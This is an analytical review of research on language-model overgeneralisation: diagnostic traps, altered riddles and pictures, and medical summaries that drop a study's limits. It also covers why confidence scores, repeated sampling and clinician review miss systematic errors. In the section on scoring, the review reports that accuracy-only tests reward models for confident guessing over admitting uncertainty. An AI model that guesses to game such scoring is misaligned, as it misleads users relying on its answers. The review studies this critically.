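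Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower trap rate than GPT-5 but was hardly any better at diagnosing the altered cases. When the models had diagnosed the original case correctly, Claude got the altered version right 29.4% of the time and GPT-5 29.1%. Claude's trap rate was lower almost entirely because it more often gave a third answer, neither the original diagnosis nor the correct one, which is not obviously better for a patient.

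It is also unclear how many of these errors are overgeneralisation in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues describe the original case as the one that statistics favour, yet they chose patients for whom the two diseases were almost equally likely. The diagnosis that the model repeats may not be the more common disease either. In the example, the model missed pulmonary embolism, which is more common overall than spontaneous pneumothorax. The pattern there was probably the whole description of a young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs.

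Swapping findings in both directions would help to separate these explanations. If a model gave whichever diagnosis the rest of the text supported, it would fail about equally often in both directions. If it substituted common diseases for rare ones, most of its errors would be diagnoses of the common disease. Chen and colleagues report consistently high trap rates for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu and anxiety. This hints that models substitute common diseases, but the study did not measure how often each disease appears in training text.

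Language models also wrote and screened the cases, and all three judges were among the 17 models and systems compared. Screening could have removed cases that most of the judges misunderstood, which may have made the test easier for them. But the judges only had to confirm a proposed diagnosis, and GPT-5's results suggest that finding the diagnosis unaided is much harder.

### Do stronger models fall into more traps?

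Chen and colleagues argue that a model that fits medical statistics better also has stronger priors, which make it more likely to miss evidence against them. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". It resembles the claim that common facts overshadow rare ones more often in larger models.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest accuracy on the original cases but also high trap rates. Among the Qwen3 models, however, the trap rate falls from 54.19% at 14 billion parameters to 43.32% at 235 billion. Nearly all of that fall occurs between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so it isn't a steady trend. It also comes more from an increase in other wrong answers than from an increase in correct ones.

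The two Lingshu models show the opposite pattern: the larger has a trap rate of 54.20% and the smaller 36.74%. But they are almost equally bad at diagnosing the altered cases. The smaller model's trap rate is lower because it more often gives an unrelated answer, so a weak model can do well on this measure just by answering erratically.

Across the 15 models that ran without added software, the correlation between accuracy on the originals and the trap rate is about 0.5. It drops to about 0.26 without the two models that got fewer than 15% of the originals right. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness. Greater ability does not seem to have protected models from these traps, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it made them more vulnerable.

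### Evidence ignored, under-weighed or explained away

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of three models, including its own. Human experts checked some of the labels and mostly agreed with them. There were three kinds of failure:

- *Blindness*: the written reasoning never mentions the decisive finding. This happened in just over 35% of GPT-5's errors.
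- *Underthinking*: the reasoning mentions the finding but gives it too little weight (43%).
- *Overthinking*: the reasoning explains the finding away, for instance by inventing a mechanism that makes it fit the old diagnosis (22%).

The three figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors, although the paper describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model mentioned the finding. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in nearly two-thirds of its errors. Similarly, the models in the medication pairs sometimes mentioned the changed fact but kept the old warning. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, so these labels are only a rough guide to the cause.

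Chen and colleagues designed a remedy for each kind of failure and combined them in a system called ECR-Agent. It first lists five possible diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical sources for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and checks which findings each disease should have produced but the account doesn't mention. Every candidate gets a score:

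score = a × matches − b × conflicts − c × missing findings

The researchers choose the weights a, b and c. The model makes the final decision using these scores, its first impression and similar cases from earlier practice.

With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, ECR-Agent cut the trap rate from 43.46% to 33.75% and raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 11.86% to 24.21%. But it also got far more of the originals right, which gave it more chances to misapply its knowledge of the ordinary cases, so the share of all pairs in which it fell into the trap rose from about 17% to 23%.

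The comparison also favours ECR-Agent because it had already worked through 853 cases from the same collection, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, and the other models had not. Without this practice, ECR-Agent's trap rate was 38.32%, so roughly half of the reduction came from the checking procedure. Two older systems that have several copies of a model debate or collaborate had trap rates of 40.34% and 41.69%, but they diagnosed fewer of the original cases correctly than Qwen3-32B did alone.

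### Familiar cues in exam questions

Kim and colleagues wrote 100 new multiple-choice questions to provoke the Einstellung effect. Many combine a familiar cue with a fact that makes the familiar answer impossible. In one, a patient who has no brain is taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting. Taking an anticoagulant often suggests bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible, citing the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording. In a question about blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

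Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. The questions required only basic medical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the errors. The models all date from early 2025 or before, though, and later ones may do better.

These questions have no paired versions, such as one about the same patient with a brain, so an individual error might come from the strangeness of the question rather than from a familiar pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the test as a measure of the Einstellung effect and that real doctors are unlikely to meet such patients.

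Most physicians also answered 20 of the 100 questions incorrectly, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those 20 right. Its explanations for these nine seemed to follow the restrictions stated in the question, which most of the physicians had overlooked.

### Knowing a rule without using it

Testing the relevant fact separately is a more direct way to rule out missing knowledge. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) did this with six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One item describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Metformin is a standard diabetes drug, but doctors should not give it to patients with kidney disease this severe, because it can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

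The main question was whether the woman's details support, contradict or leave open the statement that the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected answer was "contradict". A separate true-or-false question was whether the dose was unsafe because of her kidneys. Across all the tasks, the models averaged 91.8% on the separate questions and 25% on the main ones. They averaged 4% on the group of items that includes this one.

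Part of this large gap probably comes from the answer key. Under the paper's own definition, two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. Metformin could endanger this patient and still lower her blood sugar, so "leave open" is a reasonable answer. For another group of items, the paper's template marks the statements as contradictions, but its discussion treats "neutral" as correct. Models that reliably followed the strict definition would score very badly under this key. They would also answer consistently, and repeated runs in the metformin group did show 87% agreement. Each of the four groups had only ten items, so a few doubtful labels make a large difference.

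The separate questions were also easier because they named the danger. The main question never mentioned safety, so the model had to bring it up itself. Even with a better answer key, I would expect a sizeable gap for that reason alone.

One answer to the metformin question illustrates the problem. It described the drug as a common treatment for blood sugar, labelled the statement "neutral" and never mentioned the danger to a patient with failing kidneys. The allergy errors in RxEval were similar, since most disappeared when the investigators repeated the allergy list.

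### Riddles without the trick

Famous riddles are useful for this kind of test because models have probably seen them, with their answers, many times. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

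Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times without extended reasoning. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they treated a straightforward question as a trick question. A hundred adults, who answered six questions each, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

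Some of the altered riddles are odd questions. One asks how a boat filled with people can have more than one person on board, and the words "how is that possible" suggest a puzzle. But people who read the same words mostly gave the plain answer, so the phrasing alone can't explain the models' errors.

Fascendini and colleagues also checked which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This fits overshadowing and is more direct evidence than MedEinst provides, because it links the errors to how well a model has learned the pattern.

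Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% of all the questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to the altered riddles.

### Animals with an extra leg

Models that accept pictures make the same kind of mistake. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test of five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs.

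Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CounterCount*, using 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows something ordinary, and the other shows the same thing with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small because models often miscount larger groups anyway. The 16 models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026.

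With extended reasoning switched off, the models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores use the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so one person would probably do somewhat worse.

The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' wrong answers. Each question had four options, so if the models had miscounted at random, about a third of their errors would have matched it. The result was similar when the models had to write the number themselves, so the list of options did not cause it.

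Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. A model can get the ordinary pictures right by recognising the animal, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it is counting. Within most open model families, larger models did better on the altered pictures, which is further evidence against a general rule that stronger models are more susceptible.

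The models did worse when a picture had missing parts than when it had extra ones. They gave the usual number about 65% of the time when parts were missing, as with an animal that had three legs instead of four, and 22% to 36% of the time when parts were added. In the medication pairs, most models likewise did worse when a warning no longer applied than when a new one did. Both errors involve failing to account for something absent, but the tasks are too different to assume a common cause.

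Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors. Telling the models that some pictures were digitally altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 percentage points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, also added 4.3 points. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to prompt the usual number. Extended reasoning added an average of 3.8 points in the four open models they tested with it. They did not report its effect for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

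In the two models the researchers examined most closely, correct answers coincided with more attention to the parts in question. Artificially increasing this attention in the 14 open models raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. The change gave the models no new information, so where it corrected an answer, the model must already have had what it needed to count correctly. The average gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Even then, most of the errors remained.

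## Research summaries that drop the limits of a finding

When someone pastes a study into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the model doesn't need to recall the findings because they are in the prompt. The summary can still claim too much, usually because it drops a limit. For example, it may present the result of a trial of one dose in one group of patients as a finding about the drug in general. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such overgeneralisations in 4,900 summaries by ten models.

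### What a generic statement leaves out

A *generic* is a general statement, such as "the drug is effective", that doesn't specify how many cases it covers. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that generics such as "birds can fly" hold true despite exceptions. Generics are also vague, so "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children.

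"The drug is effective" does not specify for whom, at what dose, for how long or compared with what. Changing any of these conditions may change whether the claim is true. For example, a drug that works better than a placebo may still be worse than the standard treatment.

One of the source texts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares the trial's conclusion with the summary by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

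| Detail | Trial's conclusion | Llama's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without two other treatments (metformin or basal insulin) | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not given |
| Compared with | Placebo | Not given |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not given |
| Result | Better blood-sugar control, no effect on body mass index | "Effective and safe" for blood-sugar control |

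The summary keeps the age group and the disease but drops the dose, the comparison and the duration. It also calls the drug safe, which the trial's conclusion does not. A version that keeps the limits might read:

"Among youths with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide once a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo did over 26 weeks, with or without metformin or basal insulin. It had no effect on body mass index."

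This takes 41 words, compared with 18 for Llama's sentence. Llama's sentence may well be true, since other trials may have shown that the drug is safe, but a reader cannot learn that from this conclusion.

### Three markers of a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, the short summaries that researchers put at the top of their papers. Half came from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from four journals that cover several sciences, such as *Nature*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies from the same medical journals. They then checked how each text and each summary stated its results, looking for three markers:

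- *A generic*: "parental warmth is protective", with no mention of how many people or which ones.
- *The present tense*: "the treatment is effective" instead of "was effective", which describes only the patients in the study.
- *A recommendation*: "doctors should recommend this therapy" instead of "patients benefited from it".

Two researchers coded a text as *generalised* if it had at least one marker and as *restricted* if it had none. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with them. None of the three judged whether a broad claim was justified. In this study, an overgeneralisation is a summary that makes a broader claim than its source, whether or not the claim is true.

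In practice, the score seems to have depended on verb tense. A generic is in the present tense by definition. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted each marker separately, and the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt.

Under these rules, "dulaglutide was safe and effective" counts as restricted, although it mentions no dose or patients. The 41-word version above would count as generalised if it were in the present tense. The study's figures therefore don't directly measure how often a model drops a dose or a comparison, though many of the summaries that changed tense probably dropped such details too.

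### Results for ten models

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of those abstracts were generalised under each of up to three prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The "step by step" prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

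| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The best-known figure from the study, 73%, is Llama 3.3's 93 generalised summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The researchers measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate, but Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* presents the figure as the share of cases with "inaccurate conclusions".

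The models broadened medical abstracts much more than general science ones. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalised, so the general science journals must account for 88 of them. This left little room for an increase. GPT-4 Turbo generalised in 91 of its summaries of the science abstracts and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 88, while Llama 2 and Claude 2 did so in slightly fewer than 88. The evidence for broadening therefore comes almost entirely from medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense.

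Peters and Chin-Yee conclude from a handful of models that newer ones tended to do worse. That is clearly true of Llama, which went from 51 to 89, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. But ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent model in the test, did better than both. DeepSeek also did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 with the simple prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude, because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But its count of overgeneralised summaries rose from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions. ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, only one more, and they list it among the six models that overgeneralised. The p-value for ChatGPT-4.5, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was 0.047. This misses the threshold of 0.025 they had set for this analysis, so only five models meet it.

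### Why asking for accuracy backfired

The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek's count of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test this. Summary length may be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one marker, so if the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, those summaries had more chances to include one.

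The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't tell a model which details to preserve. A prompt that asked for the patients, dose, comparison and duration might work better, since the DoseBench checklist, which named the facts to check, did reduce wrong approvals of painkiller doses. Max Rollwage of Limbic, which makes AI for mental health care, said that more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results (Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*).

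Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks its words, did help. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, than at 0.7. Most people can't do this because ordinary chat websites don't offer the setting.

### Was the human comparison fair?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones.

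Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. They describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain one, and news reports repeated this, but the phrase overstates the difference. Odds compare the cases where something happens with the cases where it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries were generalised, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were generalised, less than three times as many. The odds ratio also varied greatly between systems, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, was not in this comparison.

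Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Journal Watch is a narrow standard, since its authors write cautiously for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this in their paper, noting that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate and that the models were never told whom to write for. The result shows that three chatbots, given a plain request, wrote more broadly than careful specialists, but they may not write more broadly than the press releases and news stories from which most people learn about research.

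Grawitch makes the same complaint about abstracts. He considers them deliberately cautious and points out that researchers routinely go further in their discussion sections, where they interpret their results. But the models also wrote broader conclusions than the full articles, with odds 6.7 times as high.

There is also some evidence that abstracts are not especially cautious. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in different sections of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, and in the humanities and social science journals the sections were about equal. These ratings come from a single model, though, and measure how strong a claim is, not how many people it covers.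 The most prestigious medical journals may also differ from MDPI's.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Grawitch mainly objects that a change of wording need not distort a finding. Many readers would infer "the treatment works" from "the treatment worked in this study", and they expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. He accepts that the models depart from the wording of abstracts but thinks the study cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

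Peters and Chin-Yee already answered this in their 2025 paper. They agree that generics can be useful and are sometimes justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text claims. This establishes what a faithful summary is, but not whether an unfaithful one misleads readers.

A follow-up study by the same two researchers and three others comes closest to addressing that point. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and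 DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

Overall, past-tense conclusions scored about a third of a point lower than generics. The difference was larger among psychologists, whose ratings dropped by about half a point more than laypeople's did. Laypeople rated the past-tense version only somewhat below the generic. Peters and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Clelland and Haigh in which laypeople saw no difference in how widely the two kinds of statement applied.

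This gives Grawitch's objection some support, at least for changes of tense. If lay readers generalise from "was effective" anyway, a model that writes "is effective" does them little extra harm. It also undermines one of the 2025 paper's remedies, that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. Neither finding applies to the other details missing from the dulaglutide summary, such as the dose, which readers cannot recover however they interpret the verb.

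Peters and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the ratings. A participant who gives a high score to a generic sentence may believe that the finding applies to everyone, or may merely understand the sentence to mean that it does.

### Are the results out of date?

The summary test included no models newer than March 2025, and there seems to be no published replication with 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the 2025 paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably broaden its claims. He calls this result anecdotal, and one article is too few to show that the problem has gone.

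The follow-up study provides weak evidence in the other direction. Peters and colleagues asked models and people which of four sentences best reported a medium-sized, statistically significant result. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in 4% and mostly preferred "this study suggests". Summarising an article is a different task, so these figures do not predict how often either model would drop a limit.

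### A condition lost in rewriting

In the methotrexate example, the model gives a wrong detail, the daily interval, but a summary can mislead even when every detail in it is correct. The model leaves out a condition, and a reader then applies the finding to a patient unlike those in the trial. This makes the three-part test for overgeneralisation hard to apply, because there is often no single wrong answer to compare with the common one. Paired abstracts would help. If two abstracts differed only in trial length, 26 weeks or five years, and the model summarised both in the same words, it would clearly have ignored that condition.

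The allergy errors in RxEval are a closer parallel because the deciding fact was also in the prompt. But an abstract is far shorter than a hospital record, so distance within the prompt is less likely to explain a missing dose.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. Chin-Yee told Utrecht University that models may pick up broad claims from their training texts, since scientists often overgeneralise too. The 88 generalised science abstracts fit this idea. Live Science reports that Patricia Thaine of the company Private AI blames simplified science journalism in the training data. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. ChatGPT-5 generated a similar justification for using the generic, calling it "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use", but such explanations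 are weak evidence of the cause.

*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with chatbots having learned a style that removes caution from the texts they help to write. Thelwall cites a study in which hedging in the journal *Science* had already declined between 1997 and 2021, so at least part of the trend may have other causes.

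The temperature result fits poorly with a simple account of learned style. If broad wording were the most likely wording, it should be most common at temperature 0, but it was less common there. Length may also matter, because any summary has to leave something out and limits take up a lot of words, as the two versions of the dulaglutide sentence show. Researchers would need to compare summaries from the same model before and after training on human ratings to test the effect of those ratings. Peters and Chin-Yee compared only released models, which differ in many other ways.

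## Why confidence scores and readers miss these errors

Developers can't prevent every overgeneralisation, but they can try to catch wrong answers before anyone acts on them. The software could hold back low-confidence answers or compare several answers to the same question, and a reader could check the rest. These checks can find scattered mistakes, but they tend to miss errors caused by a rule that the model applies everywhere with the same confidence.

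### A well-calibrated model that fails every exception

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about how often to take a medicine. The usual rule holds for 950 of them, and the other 50 are exceptions. The model applies the rule every time and always states 95% confidence. It gets 950 answers right, so its accuracy is also 95% and it is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong on every exception.

Calibration hides these errors because it is an average over many questions. For example, if a model's confidence is 5 points too low on 950 ordinary questions and 95 points too high on 50 exceptions, the gaps cancel (950 × 5 = 50 × 95) and its average confidence matches its overall accuracy.

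A confidence threshold doesn't help either. A hospital that displays only answers with at least 90% confidence would display all 1,000, including the 50 wrong ones. With a threshold of 96%, it would display none.

Another model might assign 100% confidence to its answers to the ordinary questions and 0% to its wrong answers to the exceptions. It is also perfectly calibrated, but here the 90% threshold blocks exactly the 50 errors. A useful confidence score must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee that.

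Spot checks are not much better. If a reader checks 20 random answers and recognises any error on sight, the chance of finding none is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. The reader would need to check 59 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But someone who knew which questions were exceptions could check 20 of those and find 20 errors.

### How training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

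error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold. The last two terms are small for a well-calibrated model when false statements far outnumber valid ones.

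A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, for example, so it can't tell the true date from false ones unless it has seen the true date in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no false statements. By the same formula, a model that made no such errors would have to be badly calibrated.

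This only partly explains overgeneralisation. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a wrong one could be almost any date, but an overgeneralised dosing interval is wrong in a predictable direction. The paper lists unusual questions as a separate source of error. Its example, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", resembles the altered riddles, but the paper does not analyse such cases in detail.

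The second stage is the later training and testing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

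*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; revised version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers.

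### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

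This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty for an error is 9 points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The model that applies its rule to all 1,000 questions still gains by answering:

0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5

The model earns 500 points in total, while declining every question would earn none. It loses 450 points on the exceptions, but it can't decline only those questions because it is equally confident on all of them. At t = 0.99, each error loses 99 points and the expected score falls to −4 per question. The model should then decline every question, including the 950 it would have answered correctly.

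The penalty helps only if the model can tell which questions are exceptions. If it declined only those 50 questions, it would score 950 points at t = 0.9. This supports the proposal, because a developer who taught the model to do this would gain 450 points, but none on a test of plain accuracy. However, the scoring rule doesn't show developers how to teach this skill. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but a model that overgeneralises may be no less certain about the exceptions than about anything else.

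Leading models also answer too often when they are uncertain, even when errors are penalised. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring in each prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but all four scored below zero when an error meant losing 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question.

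### Asking the same question several times

A program can also ignore what a model states about its confidence and check whether its answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is a measure of this agreement. The program collects several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning, such as "once a day" and "every 24 hours". If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

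H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two meanings. In the toy mixture for methotrexate, with 61% for "daily" and 39% for "weekly", H is about 0.97, a clear warning. If 99% of the model's answers were "daily" instead, H would be only 0.08, and ten answers in a row would all give the same wrong schedule about 90% of the time.

Repeated sampling would have flagged many of the antibiotic doses that varied several-fold between runs, but it cannot detect an error when the model applies the same wrong rule every time. A majority vote can make the results worse, because it selects the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

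Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check of this kind on the same four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows the results with no stated penalty, as percentages of all questions. The published scores are the share of right answers and the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers. The other columns are calculated from these.

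| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check, which requires one extra answer and a comparison, removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5. Wrong answers still passed the check on 9% to 20% of all questions, either because the model made the same mistake twice or because it judged two different answers to be consistent. More samples would catch some of these errors, but not the ones a model repeats every time. SimpleQA consists mostly of isolated facts, so the results don't show how the check would perform on exceptions to a rule.

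Changing a word in the question, as CoDA does by masking words, is more likely to expose a stable error than repeating the question. But an unchanged answer only suggests an error and doesn't prove one, because many drugs share the same dosing interval.

### Do clinicians notice?

The 36% figure for the spot check assumes that the reader recognises every error. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in April 2025, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to correct the errors adequately, which would imply a group of only about 20.

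If a reader in the 1,000-question example also missed two-thirds of the errors, they would notice an error in a randomly chosen answer only about 1.7% of the time (0.05 ÷ 3). The chance of checking 20 answers and noticing nothing wrong would rise from 36% to about 71%.

Experience only partly protects readers from missing these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and believed the score came from a new AI product. The investigators made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

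| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the evidence against each wrong suggestion in front of them, as a pharmacist might have a patient's kidney results. But the radiologists were reading images, and the investigators had made up the suggestions. Fluent prose from a language model might be even more persuasive, although the review found no study that tested this directly.

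*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice into which the investigators had inserted clinically significant errors. The group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

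This comparison can't fully separate two effects. The physicians given flawed advice may have followed the errors, or they may simply have missed the help the other group received. A third group with no advice would have shown which effect was larger.

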